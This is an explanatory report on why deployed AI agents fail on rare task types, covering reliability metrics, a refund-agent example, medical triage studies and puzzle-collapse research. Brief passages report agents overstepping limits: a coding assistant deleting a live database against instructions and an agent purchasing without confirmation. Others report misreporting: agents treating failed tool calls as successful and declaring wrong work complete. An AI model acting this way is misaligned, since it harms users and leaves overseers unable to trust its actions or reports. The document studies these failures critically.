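# Distribution-edge failure in deployed AI agents

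## AI agents, task distributions and the meaning of reliability

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, calls a software tool and reads the result until it finishes a task. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents. An agent can be dependable on most of this work and still fail on a case that looks almost the same as the others. This report calls that pattern "distribution-edge failure", which is not an established term. The distribution is the mix of tasks an agent receives, including how often each kind occurs. The edge is where the agent's success rate falls below the level its use requires.

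### The agent loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, breaks the loop into three steps. The agent plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes what happened, and then starts over. The language model does the planning, but it only produces text, so other software has to turn that text into actions, such as a database query, and feed the results back. Reid and colleagues call the software that runs the loop the "harness" and the software that adds tools and memory the "scaffold". Many engineers use "scaffold" for both, which is enough for most purposes.

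Take an invented example, a refund agent in an online shop. It has tools for looking up an order, reading a payment record, issuing a refund and messaging the customer. Under the shop's policy, customers have 30 days from delivery to ask for a refund, the money goes back the way it came, and the customer must confirm first. A customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The agent then works through six steps:

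1. It looks up the order and finds that the kettle arrived six days ago.
2. It compares the date with the policy and concludes that the customer qualifies.
3. It reads the payment record and finds a card payment of £40.
4. It asks the customer to confirm a £40 refund to the card, and the customer agrees.
5. It issues the refund and reads the tool's confirmation.
6. It tells the customer that the money is on its way.

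*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a setting much like this one, a simulated shop where an agent with fifteen tools and a written policy serves customers played by a second language model. It grades the agent mainly by comparing the shop's database at the end of the conversation with the one correct end state.

In a variant of this case, the customer paid £25 by card and £15 with a gift card. The customer's message is word for word the same, and the difference appears only in the payment record at step 3. An agent that sends all £40 to the card breaks the policy, and nothing in the conversation shows the mistake.

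### Training distribution and deployment distribution

A language model's training distribution is the mix of text, code and practice tasks it learned from. The deployment distribution is the mix of tasks an agent encounters once real people use it. The two distributions are never quite the same, and the deployment distribution keeps changing.

An agent's overall success rate can fall when the mix of requests changes, even if its ability on each kind of request stays the same. Let Q(x) be the share of requests that belong to kind x, and let p(x) be the agent's chance of handling that kind correctly. The overall success rate is the sum of Q(x) × p(x) over all kinds. Suppose the refund agent succeeds on 98% of ordinary refunds and 40% of refunds that involve a gift card, and gift cards make up 5% of requests. Its overall success rate is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40, or about 95%. If the gift-card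 share rises to 20% in January, when people return their presents, the overall rate drops to about 86%.

The shop can observe its deployment distribution by logging requests, but it cannot observe the training distribution. The companies that sell the leading models do not publish their training data, and a developer who buys access sees only the model's outputs. So the developer cannot look up whether the model was trained on split payments, or on how many.

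Specialists have the same difficulty. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had engineers write 100 new tasks to test coding agents on changes that no model had seen. The team compared the tasks with 499,647 records from 93 public benchmark datasets to rule out copies. But the tasks sit inside public code, which the team can only judge to be "likely in training data". Sometimes a model's own output gives better evidence. Vrdoljak and colleagues recount that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on one well-known coding benchmark in February 2026, after an audit found faulty tasks and signs that leading models had memorised the reference solutions. Such evidence comes late and covers only the tasks that someone thought to probe.

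### Capability and reliability

An agent is capable of a task if it can succeed at it, and reliable if it succeeds every time it has to. A single test run cannot distinguish the two, because the same agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Language models normally choose each word partly at random. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, switched that randomness off where the models allowed it, and outcomes still varied between runs. Rounding in the hardware's arithmetic and changes in server load are enough to change a result.

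The basic measure of reliability is the success rate, the share of attempts that end correctly. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It suits work such as programming, where a developer can run several attempts through automatic tests and keep one that passes. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed, for work such as customer service, where each attempt reaches a real customer. In their tests, the request stays the same while the simulated customer's wording varies, so pass^5 is roughly the chance that five customers with the same problem all get the right result.

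If a task has success chance p, and the attempts are independent (one outcome does not change the odds of another), the formulas are short:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

For a task that the agent solves 90% of the time, pass@5 is 99.999% and pass^5 is 0.9^5, or 59%. A programmer who can pick the best of five attempts will almost always get a correct result, but if the same agent does the task once for each of five customers, it will fail at least one of them about four times in ten.

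In practice, testers don't know p and have to estimate it. With n trials and c successes, Yao and colleagues divide the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k trials from all n. For nine successes in ten trials and k = 5, that gives 126/252, or 50%, because five trials drawn from the ten have an even chance of including the one failure. Raising 0.9 to the fifth power would give 59%, but on small samples this method overestimates on average.

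The value of p differs from task to task. Imagine one agent that solves every task 90% of the time, and another that always solves 90% of tasks and never solves the rest. Both have a 90% success rate, but pass^5, averaged over tasks, is 59% for the first and 90% for the second. The second agent has a sharp edge between the tasks it can and cannot solve. A developer who knows where that edge is can route work around it, which is not possible when any task might fail.

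Real agents lie between these extremes. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models twenty times on each of 507 business tasks, including refunds, insurance claims and hotel bookings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had an average success rate of 66.50% and a pass^20 of 47.53%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%. So it solves a large block of tasks practically every time, and most of its failures fall outside that block. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, averaged 57.37%, nine points lower, but its pass^20 was 17.60%, about thirty points lower, so a buyer comparing only the averages would have badly underrated the difference.

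The ranking of two models can even reverse depending on whether they must solve a task once or every time. Vrdoljak and colleagues gave each model five runs at each of their 100 coding tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 36. But GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks on all five runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 9. Which model is better therefore depends on whether someone can check several attempts before using one.

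Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Gains in capability therefore do not guarantee comparable gains in reliability, even though an agent that never fails has a pass^k of 100% for any k. The evidence is limited to two benchmarks. Reliability improved moderately on one, which had only 26 tasks left after the team removed those with known errors, and hardly at all on the other, a set of open-ended assistant tasks.

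Agents also fail some tasks consistently. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares agents on tasks with and without added hazards in their surroundings. It counts a task as a reliability loss if the agent still solves it on some attempts but not all, and as a capability loss if the agent no longer solves it on any. All 13 models that made four attempts per task lost more capability than reliability, which means that much of the loss remained even with repeated attempts.

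A success rate also needs a definition of success. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could issue a return without the customer's confirmation, against policy, and still get full marks because the final database is correct. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a claim of reliability is meaningless without a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence. They hold that average benchmark accuracy measures only capability, so "the refund agent is 95% accurate" would not be enough. A claim with all three elements might be that the agent sends the right amount to the right place, after confirmation, for at least 99% of orders with a single payment method, according to logs from the past three months. Pan and colleagues add that changing the model, instructions or tools can invalidate the evidence, and that an agent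 behaves reliably when it stops and passes a doubtful case to a person.

### Older names for the same concern

Long before language models existed, researchers worried about programs that do well inside their field and badly just outside it. In the 1980s they worried about expert systems, which applied the knowledge of human specialists to a narrow domain. McCarthy (1984) called these systems "brittle" because they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually did not recognise their own limitations. MYCIN, which diagnosed bacterial diseases, had no ordinary knowledge of life and death, so it replied "unrecognized response" when a user entered that the patient was dead.

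In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) described the same weakness in large software generally, which broke on problems its builders had not foreseen. Their remedy was a huge store of common-sense knowledge. They argued that a program could fall back on more general knowledge, as people do when their expertise runs out. Language models now pick up a great deal of general knowledge from text, and they seldom stop at "unrecognized response". The drawback is that their failures can be harder to spot than MYCIN's non-answer.

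In machine learning, distribution shift usually means that a model receives data unlike the data it learned from. A good test score predicts later performance only if the later cases resemble the test cases. In *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, Vinay (2025) lists such shifts among fifteen ways that systems built on language models fail, and notes that the responses stay coherent but fit the wrong domain. The gift-card refunds in January involve both distribution shift, which is a change in the cases the system has to handle, and brittleness, which is a property of the system itself.

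The newest name, "jagged frontier", comes from a 2023 experiment with management consultants who used GPT-4. It describes how AI can be strong at one task and weak at a closely related one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) applies the term to current systems and adds that whether people or machines do better depends on the length of the task and how much reliability the work demands. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 68.62% of retail tasks but 8.30% of car insurance tasks, though both consist of looking up records, following a policy and updating a database. Its successor, Claude Opus 5, reached 65.80% on insurance, and its weakest area was travel booking, at 49.95%. Because the weakest area changed between versions, a developer who had found the old one would have had to search again.

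### When an error becomes an action

A chatbot's mistake causes harm when a reader relies on it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Pan and colleagues cite, a customer was harmed by relying on an airline chatbot's wrong information about bereavement fares. A customer who had checked the airline's rules could have caught the error in time. The refund agent moves the money itself, so nobody sees its mistake until the money has moved.

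Rabanser and colleagues list cases from real use in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In their customer-service tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation for every model.

The later steps of a task also build on the earlier ones. If the refund agent misreads the payment record at step 3, it asks the customer to confirm the wrong refund at step 4 and issues it at step 5, with each of these later steps correct given the one before. Such errors compound over long tasks. Vinay points out that fabricated information in a chat is at least visible to the user, whereas in a chain of tools it passes to later steps without any error signal. In some of the failures that Li and colleagues examined, the agent carried on after a failed tool call as if it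 had worked. In about a tenth of the failures, on average across models, the agent's change to a record went through but was wrong, and the agent might still report the job as complete.

People therefore get fewer chances to step in, a concern that Reid and colleagues take from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. How much this matters depends on who checks the agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable as a system that runs alone. For the refund agent, the same success rate can fall inside the edge when a clerk approves each payment and outside it when nobody does.

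## What the edge of reliable competence is, and why users misjudge it

An agent's reliable region is the set of tasks on which its success rate is high enough for the job. The edge is the boundary of that region. The required rate depends on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

### How the cost of a mistake sets the edge

Suppose the refund agent decides requests and pays customers with nobody checking. Let w be the value of the clerk's time that the shop saves on each request, L the loss from each mistake, and p the agent's chance of getting a request right. The agent is worth using if the saving at least covers the expected loss, which is (1 − p) × L. This gives the lowest acceptable success rate:

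- required success rate = 1 − w/L

If an agent saves £3 per request and each mistake costs £60 in lost money and complaint handling, it must handle at least 95% of requests correctly to break even (1 − 3/60).

If the agent only drafts each decision and a clerk checks it before any money moves, the shop saves less, say £2 per request, but a wrong draft costs only £4 of the clerk's time. The required rate falls to 1 − 2/4, or 50%. The agent can therefore draft decisions on many requests that are too risky for it to handle unattended. This assumes that the clerk notices every wrong draft, but people often miss errors.

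The formula also assumes that clerks never make mistakes. If clerks get a share h of requests right, the agent has to reach only h − w/L, which is 93% when clerks are right 98% of the time. The loss also varies between requests. A wrong refund on a £4,000 sofa costs more than one on a kettle, so sofa refunds need a higher success rate. Few people would put a price on a mistake that could kill someone, so whoever is responsible has to choose the required rate directly in those cases.

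### How an average hides the edge

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day (these figures replace the earlier ones). Of these, 900 are ordinary, like the cracked kettle. Another 80 are less common, such as the return of one item from a discounted bundle. The last 20 are rare, such as a refund for an order paid partly with a gift card and partly with a bank card that has since expired. The last two columns show what the shop gains or loses each day by using the agent, at the costs given above.

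| Kind of request | Requests a day | Success rate | Failures a day | Agent unattended | Agent drafts, clerk checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 99% | 9 | +£2,160 | +£1,764 |
| Less usual | 80 | 90% | 8 | −£240 | +£128 |
| Rare | 20 | 30% | 14 | −£780 | −£16 |
| All | 1,000 | 96.9% | 31 | +£1,140 | +£1,876 |

The agent's average success rate of 96.9% is above the required 95%, but it is reliable enough to work unattended only on ordinary requests. Rare requests are 2% of the total and cause 14 of the 31 failures. If the shop limits the unattended agent to ordinary requests and leaves the other 100 to clerks, its daily gain rises from £1,140 to £2,160. Having the agent draft decisions on the 80 less usual requests adds another £128.

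The result depends on how the shop sorts its requests. If the agent always handles 72 of the less usual requests correctly and always fails on the other 8, the edge lies within that group. A useful grouping puts requests with similar success rates together, using features the shop can see before the agent starts work.

### Failures with other causes

A distribution-edge failure happens when an agent has all the necessary tools but fails on a genuine request from its normal mix of work. In a log of failed refunds, it can look the same as several other problems that need different remedies.

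Drift is a change over time, either in the mix of requests, as when gift-card refunds rise in January, or in the agent itself, as when its supplier updates the model. Comparing success rates before and after some date can reveal drift, whereas the agent in the table has been failing on rare requests since its first day. Drift and edge failure often occur together, since a change in the mix can send more requests past an existing edge.

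In a deliberate attack, someone chooses the input to make the agent fail. A customer might write a message designed to trigger a second refund. Success rates on honest requests are a poor guide to the damage this can do, because an attacker who finds one rare request that produces an overpayment can send it a thousand times.

Some failures come from a missing tool or permission. If the refund agent has no tool for putting money back on a gift card, it will fail on every split payment however good the model is. The shop can check by adding the tool and rerunning the same request. If the agent now succeeds, the missing tool caused the failure, not the model.

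### Why difficulty for people is a poor guide

Users mostly see an agent do ordinary work. If 2% of the shop's requests are rare, a manager who watches 50 requests chosen at random has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing no rare ones. Users have to guess how the agent will handle cases they have not seen, and they are likely to base that guess on their experience with people. A clerk who can explain the refund policy in detail can usually apply it to an odd payment too, but an agent that can explain the policy may not be able to.

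The best-known evidence is the experiment that gave the jagged frontier its name. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. To set a baseline, the consultants first did a task similar to the experimental one without help. They were then randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The working paper dates from September 2023, and a journal published it in March 2026 (Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026).

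One part of the experiment consisted of 18 product development and launch tasks that GPT-4 could do well. According to a summary in Business Data Solutions' *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of these tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. The other part was a business case that the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. To solve it, consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with remarks from interviews. Those without AI were right 84.5% of the time, while the two groups with GPT-4 were right 60.0% and 70.6% of the time, on average 19 percentage points lower.

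These rates are for people working with a model. Most consultants could solve the case unaided, so the drop suggests that some accepted a wrong answer from GPT-4 that they would otherwise have avoided. The 2023 working paper describes tasks on either side of the frontier as seemingly similar in difficulty, and Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that it was not obvious where the frontier lay. The evidence for harm comes from a single case, designed to make a now long-outdated model fail. It shows that skilled professionals can misjudge the edge, but not how often they meet such cases in normal work.

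### Measuring jaggedness

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a way to measure this unevenness. They start from the idea that people call AI jagged because its strengths and weaknesses differ from their own. People are uneven too, so the method compares a model with the average of a human group, which can be the general population or experts.

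A jaggedness profile lists how far the model is above or below the human average on each task. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely human scores spread around their average. For task i, let x_i be the model's score, μ_i the human average and σ_i the human standard deviation:

- z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

Morris and colleagues cap these values at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman score does not dominate the rest. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the capped values, where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the mean:

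- J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z_i − z̄)² ]

The worked example uses a mathematics contest, AIME 2025, and a set of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on the contest, where the human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so z = 1.99. It scored 41% on the puzzles, where the human average was 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so z = −1.02. The mean z is 0.49 and J is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro, the successor to that model, scored 14.25 and 75%, for z values of 2.29 and 0.47, a mean of 1.38 and a J of 0.91. The newer model was better at both tasks and less jagged (lower J), because its visual reasoning improved more than its mathematics.

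With two tasks, J is half the gap between the two z values, and a different pair could have given the opposite trend. Morris and colleagues present the figures to illustrate the method and leave measuring real models to later work.

Even a well-measured J would not locate the edge. A model that is equally bad at everything has a J of 0 and may have no reliable region at all. The cap can also hide serious weaknesses. If the shop's clerks average 95% on the rare refunds, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the refund agent's 30% is more than 21 standard deviations below their average, but the profile would show it as −3. Unlike the shop's average success rate, though, the profile shows a rare kind of task separately, so results on common tasks don't obscure it.

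The profile that developers measure on benchmarks can also differ from the one users experience. Users may not know how to prompt the model well, or the benchmark may not resemble their work. Morris and colleagues warn that people who see outstanding results in one area may overestimate the model's ability in its weakest areas. They suggest publishing profiles so that users can adjust their trust, but concede that the extra information might confuse users.

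### A disputed example: ChatGPT Health and emergencies

ChatGPT Health is a version of OpenAI's chatbot that answers consumers' medical questions but leaves any action to the patient. Soon after its launch in January 2026, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested whether it could triage, or tell people how urgently they needed care. Under-triage is advice that is not urgent enough, and over-triage is advice that is too urgent.

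The team wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added data such as test results. They ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether there was an obstacle to getting care. This produced 960 responses. Three doctors used published guidelines to set the correct level of urgency, and for half the versions they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The study calls these "edge cases" because the right answer is debatable, not because they are at the edge of an agent's ability.

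On vignettes with a single right answer, accuracy was best in the middle of the severity range. The study's supplement gives the share of correct responses at each level:

- 35.2% for patients who could stay at home
- 93.0% for those who should see a doctor within weeks
- 76.9% for those who should see one within 24 to 48 hours
- 48.4% for those who should go to an emergency department at once

The 35% and 48% in the study's abstract are therefore success rates. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 65% of responses in home-care cases and under-triaged 52% in emergencies.

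Good results in the middle of the scale may not mean better medical judgement there. A system that always answered "within weeks" would score 100% at that level and 0% at the others. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health's wrong answers did tend towards the middle of the scale.

The 52% is 33 misses in 64 responses, and all 64 involved one of two scenarios, worsening asthma or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounts for 28 of the misses. In the asthma vignette with test results, the patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. ChatGPT Health noted warning signs but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

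After a reviewer objected to the small number of emergencies, the team added a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to an emergency department in all 128 responses. The edge of its competence therefore lay between emergencies with unmistakable signs and those a doctor recognises by how the illness is developing, not between less and more severe cases. These extra tests took place more than two weeks after the main ones, possibly on a different version of the system.

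An even narrower edge appeared in tests of a banner that directs people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. One patient described a method of suicide. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only the patient's symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results, which made the patient no safer.

The sample of 960 responses is weaker evidence than its size suggests. A reviewer pointed out that the 16 conditions barely changed most answers, so the emergency figure is effectively based on four vignettes. The vignettes also weren't sampled from what users ask, so the 52% doesn't measure how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in practice. Another reviewer argued that most people in an emergency would call an ambulance. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that even rare failures can cause harm when so many people use a system.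 In the formula, the loss from a missed emergency is so large that the required success rate is close to 100%, so 48% is far too low, and the true rate could be considerably higher and still fall well short.

### OpenAI's reply and the effect of the test format

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports the company's argument that people use the product in conversation, where they can answer follow-up questions. The test instead required the system to answer a single message with one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask for more information. OpenAI added that the product was still available to only a limited number of users.

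The product has probably changed since the January tests, which used a small model listed in the study's log as GPT-5 mini. By June, OpenAI was saying, based on its own evaluations, that its free default model matched its frontier models on health questions (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*).

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much the format mattered. They gave the 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, to six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but did not test ChatGPT Health itself. They used the original wording and a version rewritten in a patient's style, and asked for either a letter or a free-text answer. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted the free-text answers into letters.

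| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable level, all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient style | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six points, but the highest rate of missed emergencies was three times the lowest. The scoring of the free answers explains part of this. For the diabetic patient without test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, seeing a doctor that day, and going to an emergency department if the readings were high. The scoring counted that as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and therefore as a miss. About 60% of all free answers were conditional in this way. The measured edge of reliable competence depends on whether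 the tester counts such answers as successes.

In a separate set of scenarios, format had the opposite effect. Three of five models recommended emergency care for an asthma patient in every free-text answer but in 24% or fewer of their letter answers. So neither format is always harder. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the models generated new responses for each format, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

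Under every format, the models under-triaged the asthma vignette without test results in most runs. This could reflect a gap in their ability or an error in the vignette's label. A doctor who reviewed some of the answers did not think that this patient clearly needed an emergency department. ChatGPT Health missed one of the four emergency vignettes in their plain versions, a much lower rate than 52%, but four answers are too few to settle anything.

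OpenAI's defence also depends on whether a chatbot asks the follow-up questions. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on cases in which the patient's information arrived in stages. When the right response was to ask for more information, the models did so only 33.5% of the time, even when told to be brief, safe and focused on action. Each response received a single label, so some answers counted as not asking may have included a question after the main advice. Still, a longer conversation can't correct early advice if the patient acts on it and stops replying.

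### Different edges in other medical fields

Later tests found weak spots elsewhere. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared models on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. Six models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reached 89% accuracy. They generally recognised emergencies, but more often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could stay at home. Half of the urology vignettes were emergencies, so a system that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%.

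In psychiatry the pattern was nearly the reverse of the one for ChatGPT Health. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026) found that the chatbots under-triaged only 23 of 415 emergency responses, or 5.5%. They did worst on patients who needed an assessment within a week, with 19.6% correct. About 97% of all their errors overstated the urgency. The instructions identified the task as psychiatric triage and defined each urgency level, which may have made the chatbots more cautious.

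The few missed emergencies do resemble the asthma case. The chatbots often recognised that the patient was deteriorating badly, but advised waiting a day or two because there was no active suicidal intent, violence or other classic sign. Someone who trusted chatbots with mid-severity cases because of the ChatGPT Health study would have relied on these chatbots where they were least accurate.

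## How sharply performance falls

The claim that AI fails suddenly beyond some point can mean that success collapses as one task becomes longer or more complex, that success differs widely between tasks that look alike, or that average success over many kinds of task drops abruptly at a certain difficulty. There is good evidence of collapse on some single tasks and of wide differences between similar ones. Averages over large collections of tasks usually decline more gradually, and all of these findings can be true of the same agent.

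### Making one puzzle harder

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, provides the best-known evidence of a sudden collapse. It tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that could be enlarged without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a stopover. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list.

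Each model gave 25 answers at each puzzle size. The models included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3-mini and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1. As the puzzles grew, accuracy declined gradually and then dropped to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Versions of the same models that did not write out long working collapsed earlier. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models began to write less working, although they were well short of their output limit. The models still failed at about the same size when the prompt included the solution method.

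Part of the sharpness comes from how this puzzle grows. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a model that copes with six disks and fails at nine has gone from 63 moves to 511. The decline looks abrupt when plotted against the number of disks, but much more gradual when plotted against the number of moves.

### The dispute over output limits and sampling

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment published the same month, argued that the collapse came from the design of the experiment. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and one move takes about ten of them. A limit of 64,000 tokens therefore leaves room for solutions with at most 12 or 13 disks. In someone else's replication of the test, a model had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

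Lawsen concedes in the revised comment that most models collapsed before nine disks, well short of the limit, and therefore suggests that they stopped early without being forced to. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move usually comes long before the end, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. Their argument is stronger, because a list that merely stopped early would contain no wrong moves.

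In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, and some combinations of passengers may not be together. Lawsen was also right that this puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the original test had marked models as failing at impossible cases. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases. They point out that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

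In the comment, Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the 15-disk solution, instead of asking them to list all 32,767 moves. The models nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for a precise success rate. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether models can carry out a long procedure themselves, and that programs for such well-known puzzles are probably in the training data.

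Both positions are reasonable because they concern different abilities. When the model could write code, the edge moved from about eight disks to at least 15. For someone deploying an agent, this means the edge depends on how the agent does the task as well as on the task.

Another objection was that sampling, the random element in a model's choice of words, caused the collapse, since a long list of moves offers many chances for an unlucky pick. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 without this randomness, and it failed at eight disks. With randomness, it had solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks and collapsed at nine. Randomness therefore did not cause the collapse, and slightly delayed it on this puzzle.

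However, the rerun is weak evidence of how steeply performance declines. With the randomness off, a model gives nearly the same answer each time it sees the same puzzle. Its success rate at any one size will therefore be close to either 0% or 100%, and the graph will show a sudden drop whatever the cause of failure.

### Using a tool for each move

An agent would normally make one move, look at the result and continue, rather than write out hundreds of moves at once. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) set up the Tower of Hanoi this way for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1. A tool moved one disk at a time, rejected illegal moves and returned the new position, so the models no longer had to produce a long list of moves or remember where the disks were.

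When choosing one move at a time, both models collapsed at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They returned to earlier positions and often repeated the moves they had made from there, even though they could see the full history. Su and colleagues suggest that a model writing the whole solution at once may benefit from solutions it memorised in training, which are less useful when it has to choose each move separately.

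This puzzle test is the closest to the agent loop, and it weakens the argument that output length explains everything. But the experiment was small. The team ran each test only once, on up to eight disks, so one unlucky run could shift the apparent limit by a disk or more. They also used the tool only with models in their ordinary mode, without extended reasoning. The models had to make each move themselves, while many real agents could write and run a program instead.

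### Puzzles that decline in different ways

Some tasks show no collapse at all. *BeyondBench*, by Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), is a collection of 44 kinds of problem that a program generates afresh for each test, so that models cannot have memorised the answers. It leaves out problems whose shortest solution would not fit in a model's output, which deals with one of the objections to Apple's tests. The team tested 101 models and found several patterns:

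- On Sudoku, models solved 80–90% of puzzles on a 4×4 grid and fewer than 10% on a 9×9 grid.
- On the Tower of Hanoi, most open-weight models did well with three to five disks and failed completely from six.
- On sorting and arithmetic, accuracy declined steadily as the lists got longer.
- On puzzles where letters stand for digits in a sum, accuracy often rose with longer words, from 78.0% to 90.4% for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS.

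A bigger problem is not always a harder one. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the longer sums may give a model more clues to work with. The Sudoku result can't show whether success fell suddenly or steadily between the two grid sizes, because they are too far apart. A 4×4 grid has 16 cells and a 9×9 grid has 81. The Tower of Hanoi result is better evidence of a sudden drop, because the sizes are next to each other.

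A later study, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026), tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at up to six levels of difficulty. Average success fell most steeply between levels 3 and 4. Stronger models reached higher levels before failing. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles it attempted and reached level 5 or 6 on most of them, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke down between levels 1 and 3 on puzzles with many constraints or steps.

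Utsho and colleagues also write that stronger models fail "gracefully", meaning that their wrong answers are still complete and in the right format, while weaker models produce something unusable. The term does not mean that success declines more gently. For an agent, a graceful failure may even be worse, because the shop's software can reject a refund instruction that makes no sense, but a well-formed refund of the wrong amount goes through.

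In the puzzle studies, results also differed widely between tasks of the same general type. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly but failed the 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues think the model had probably seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training. In the nine-puzzle study, DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube level, but it broke down early on several other puzzles. Nearly every model failed Sudoku at every level, which would have been hard to predict from the Rubik's Cube results alone.

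The two strongest models in the nine-puzzle study, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, date from 2025, and their successors can very probably solve harder puzzles. The tests are therefore better evidence of how success declines as a puzzle gets harder than of where the decline begins for current models.

### Average success on workplace tasks

Averages over many kinds of work look quite different. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT FutureTech, contrasts two ways AI could improve. In a "crashing wave", success falls steeply as tasks get longer, so each better model suddenly succeeds at tasks that earlier models almost always failed. In a "rising tide", success falls gradually as tasks get longer, and each better model does a little better on tasks of every length.

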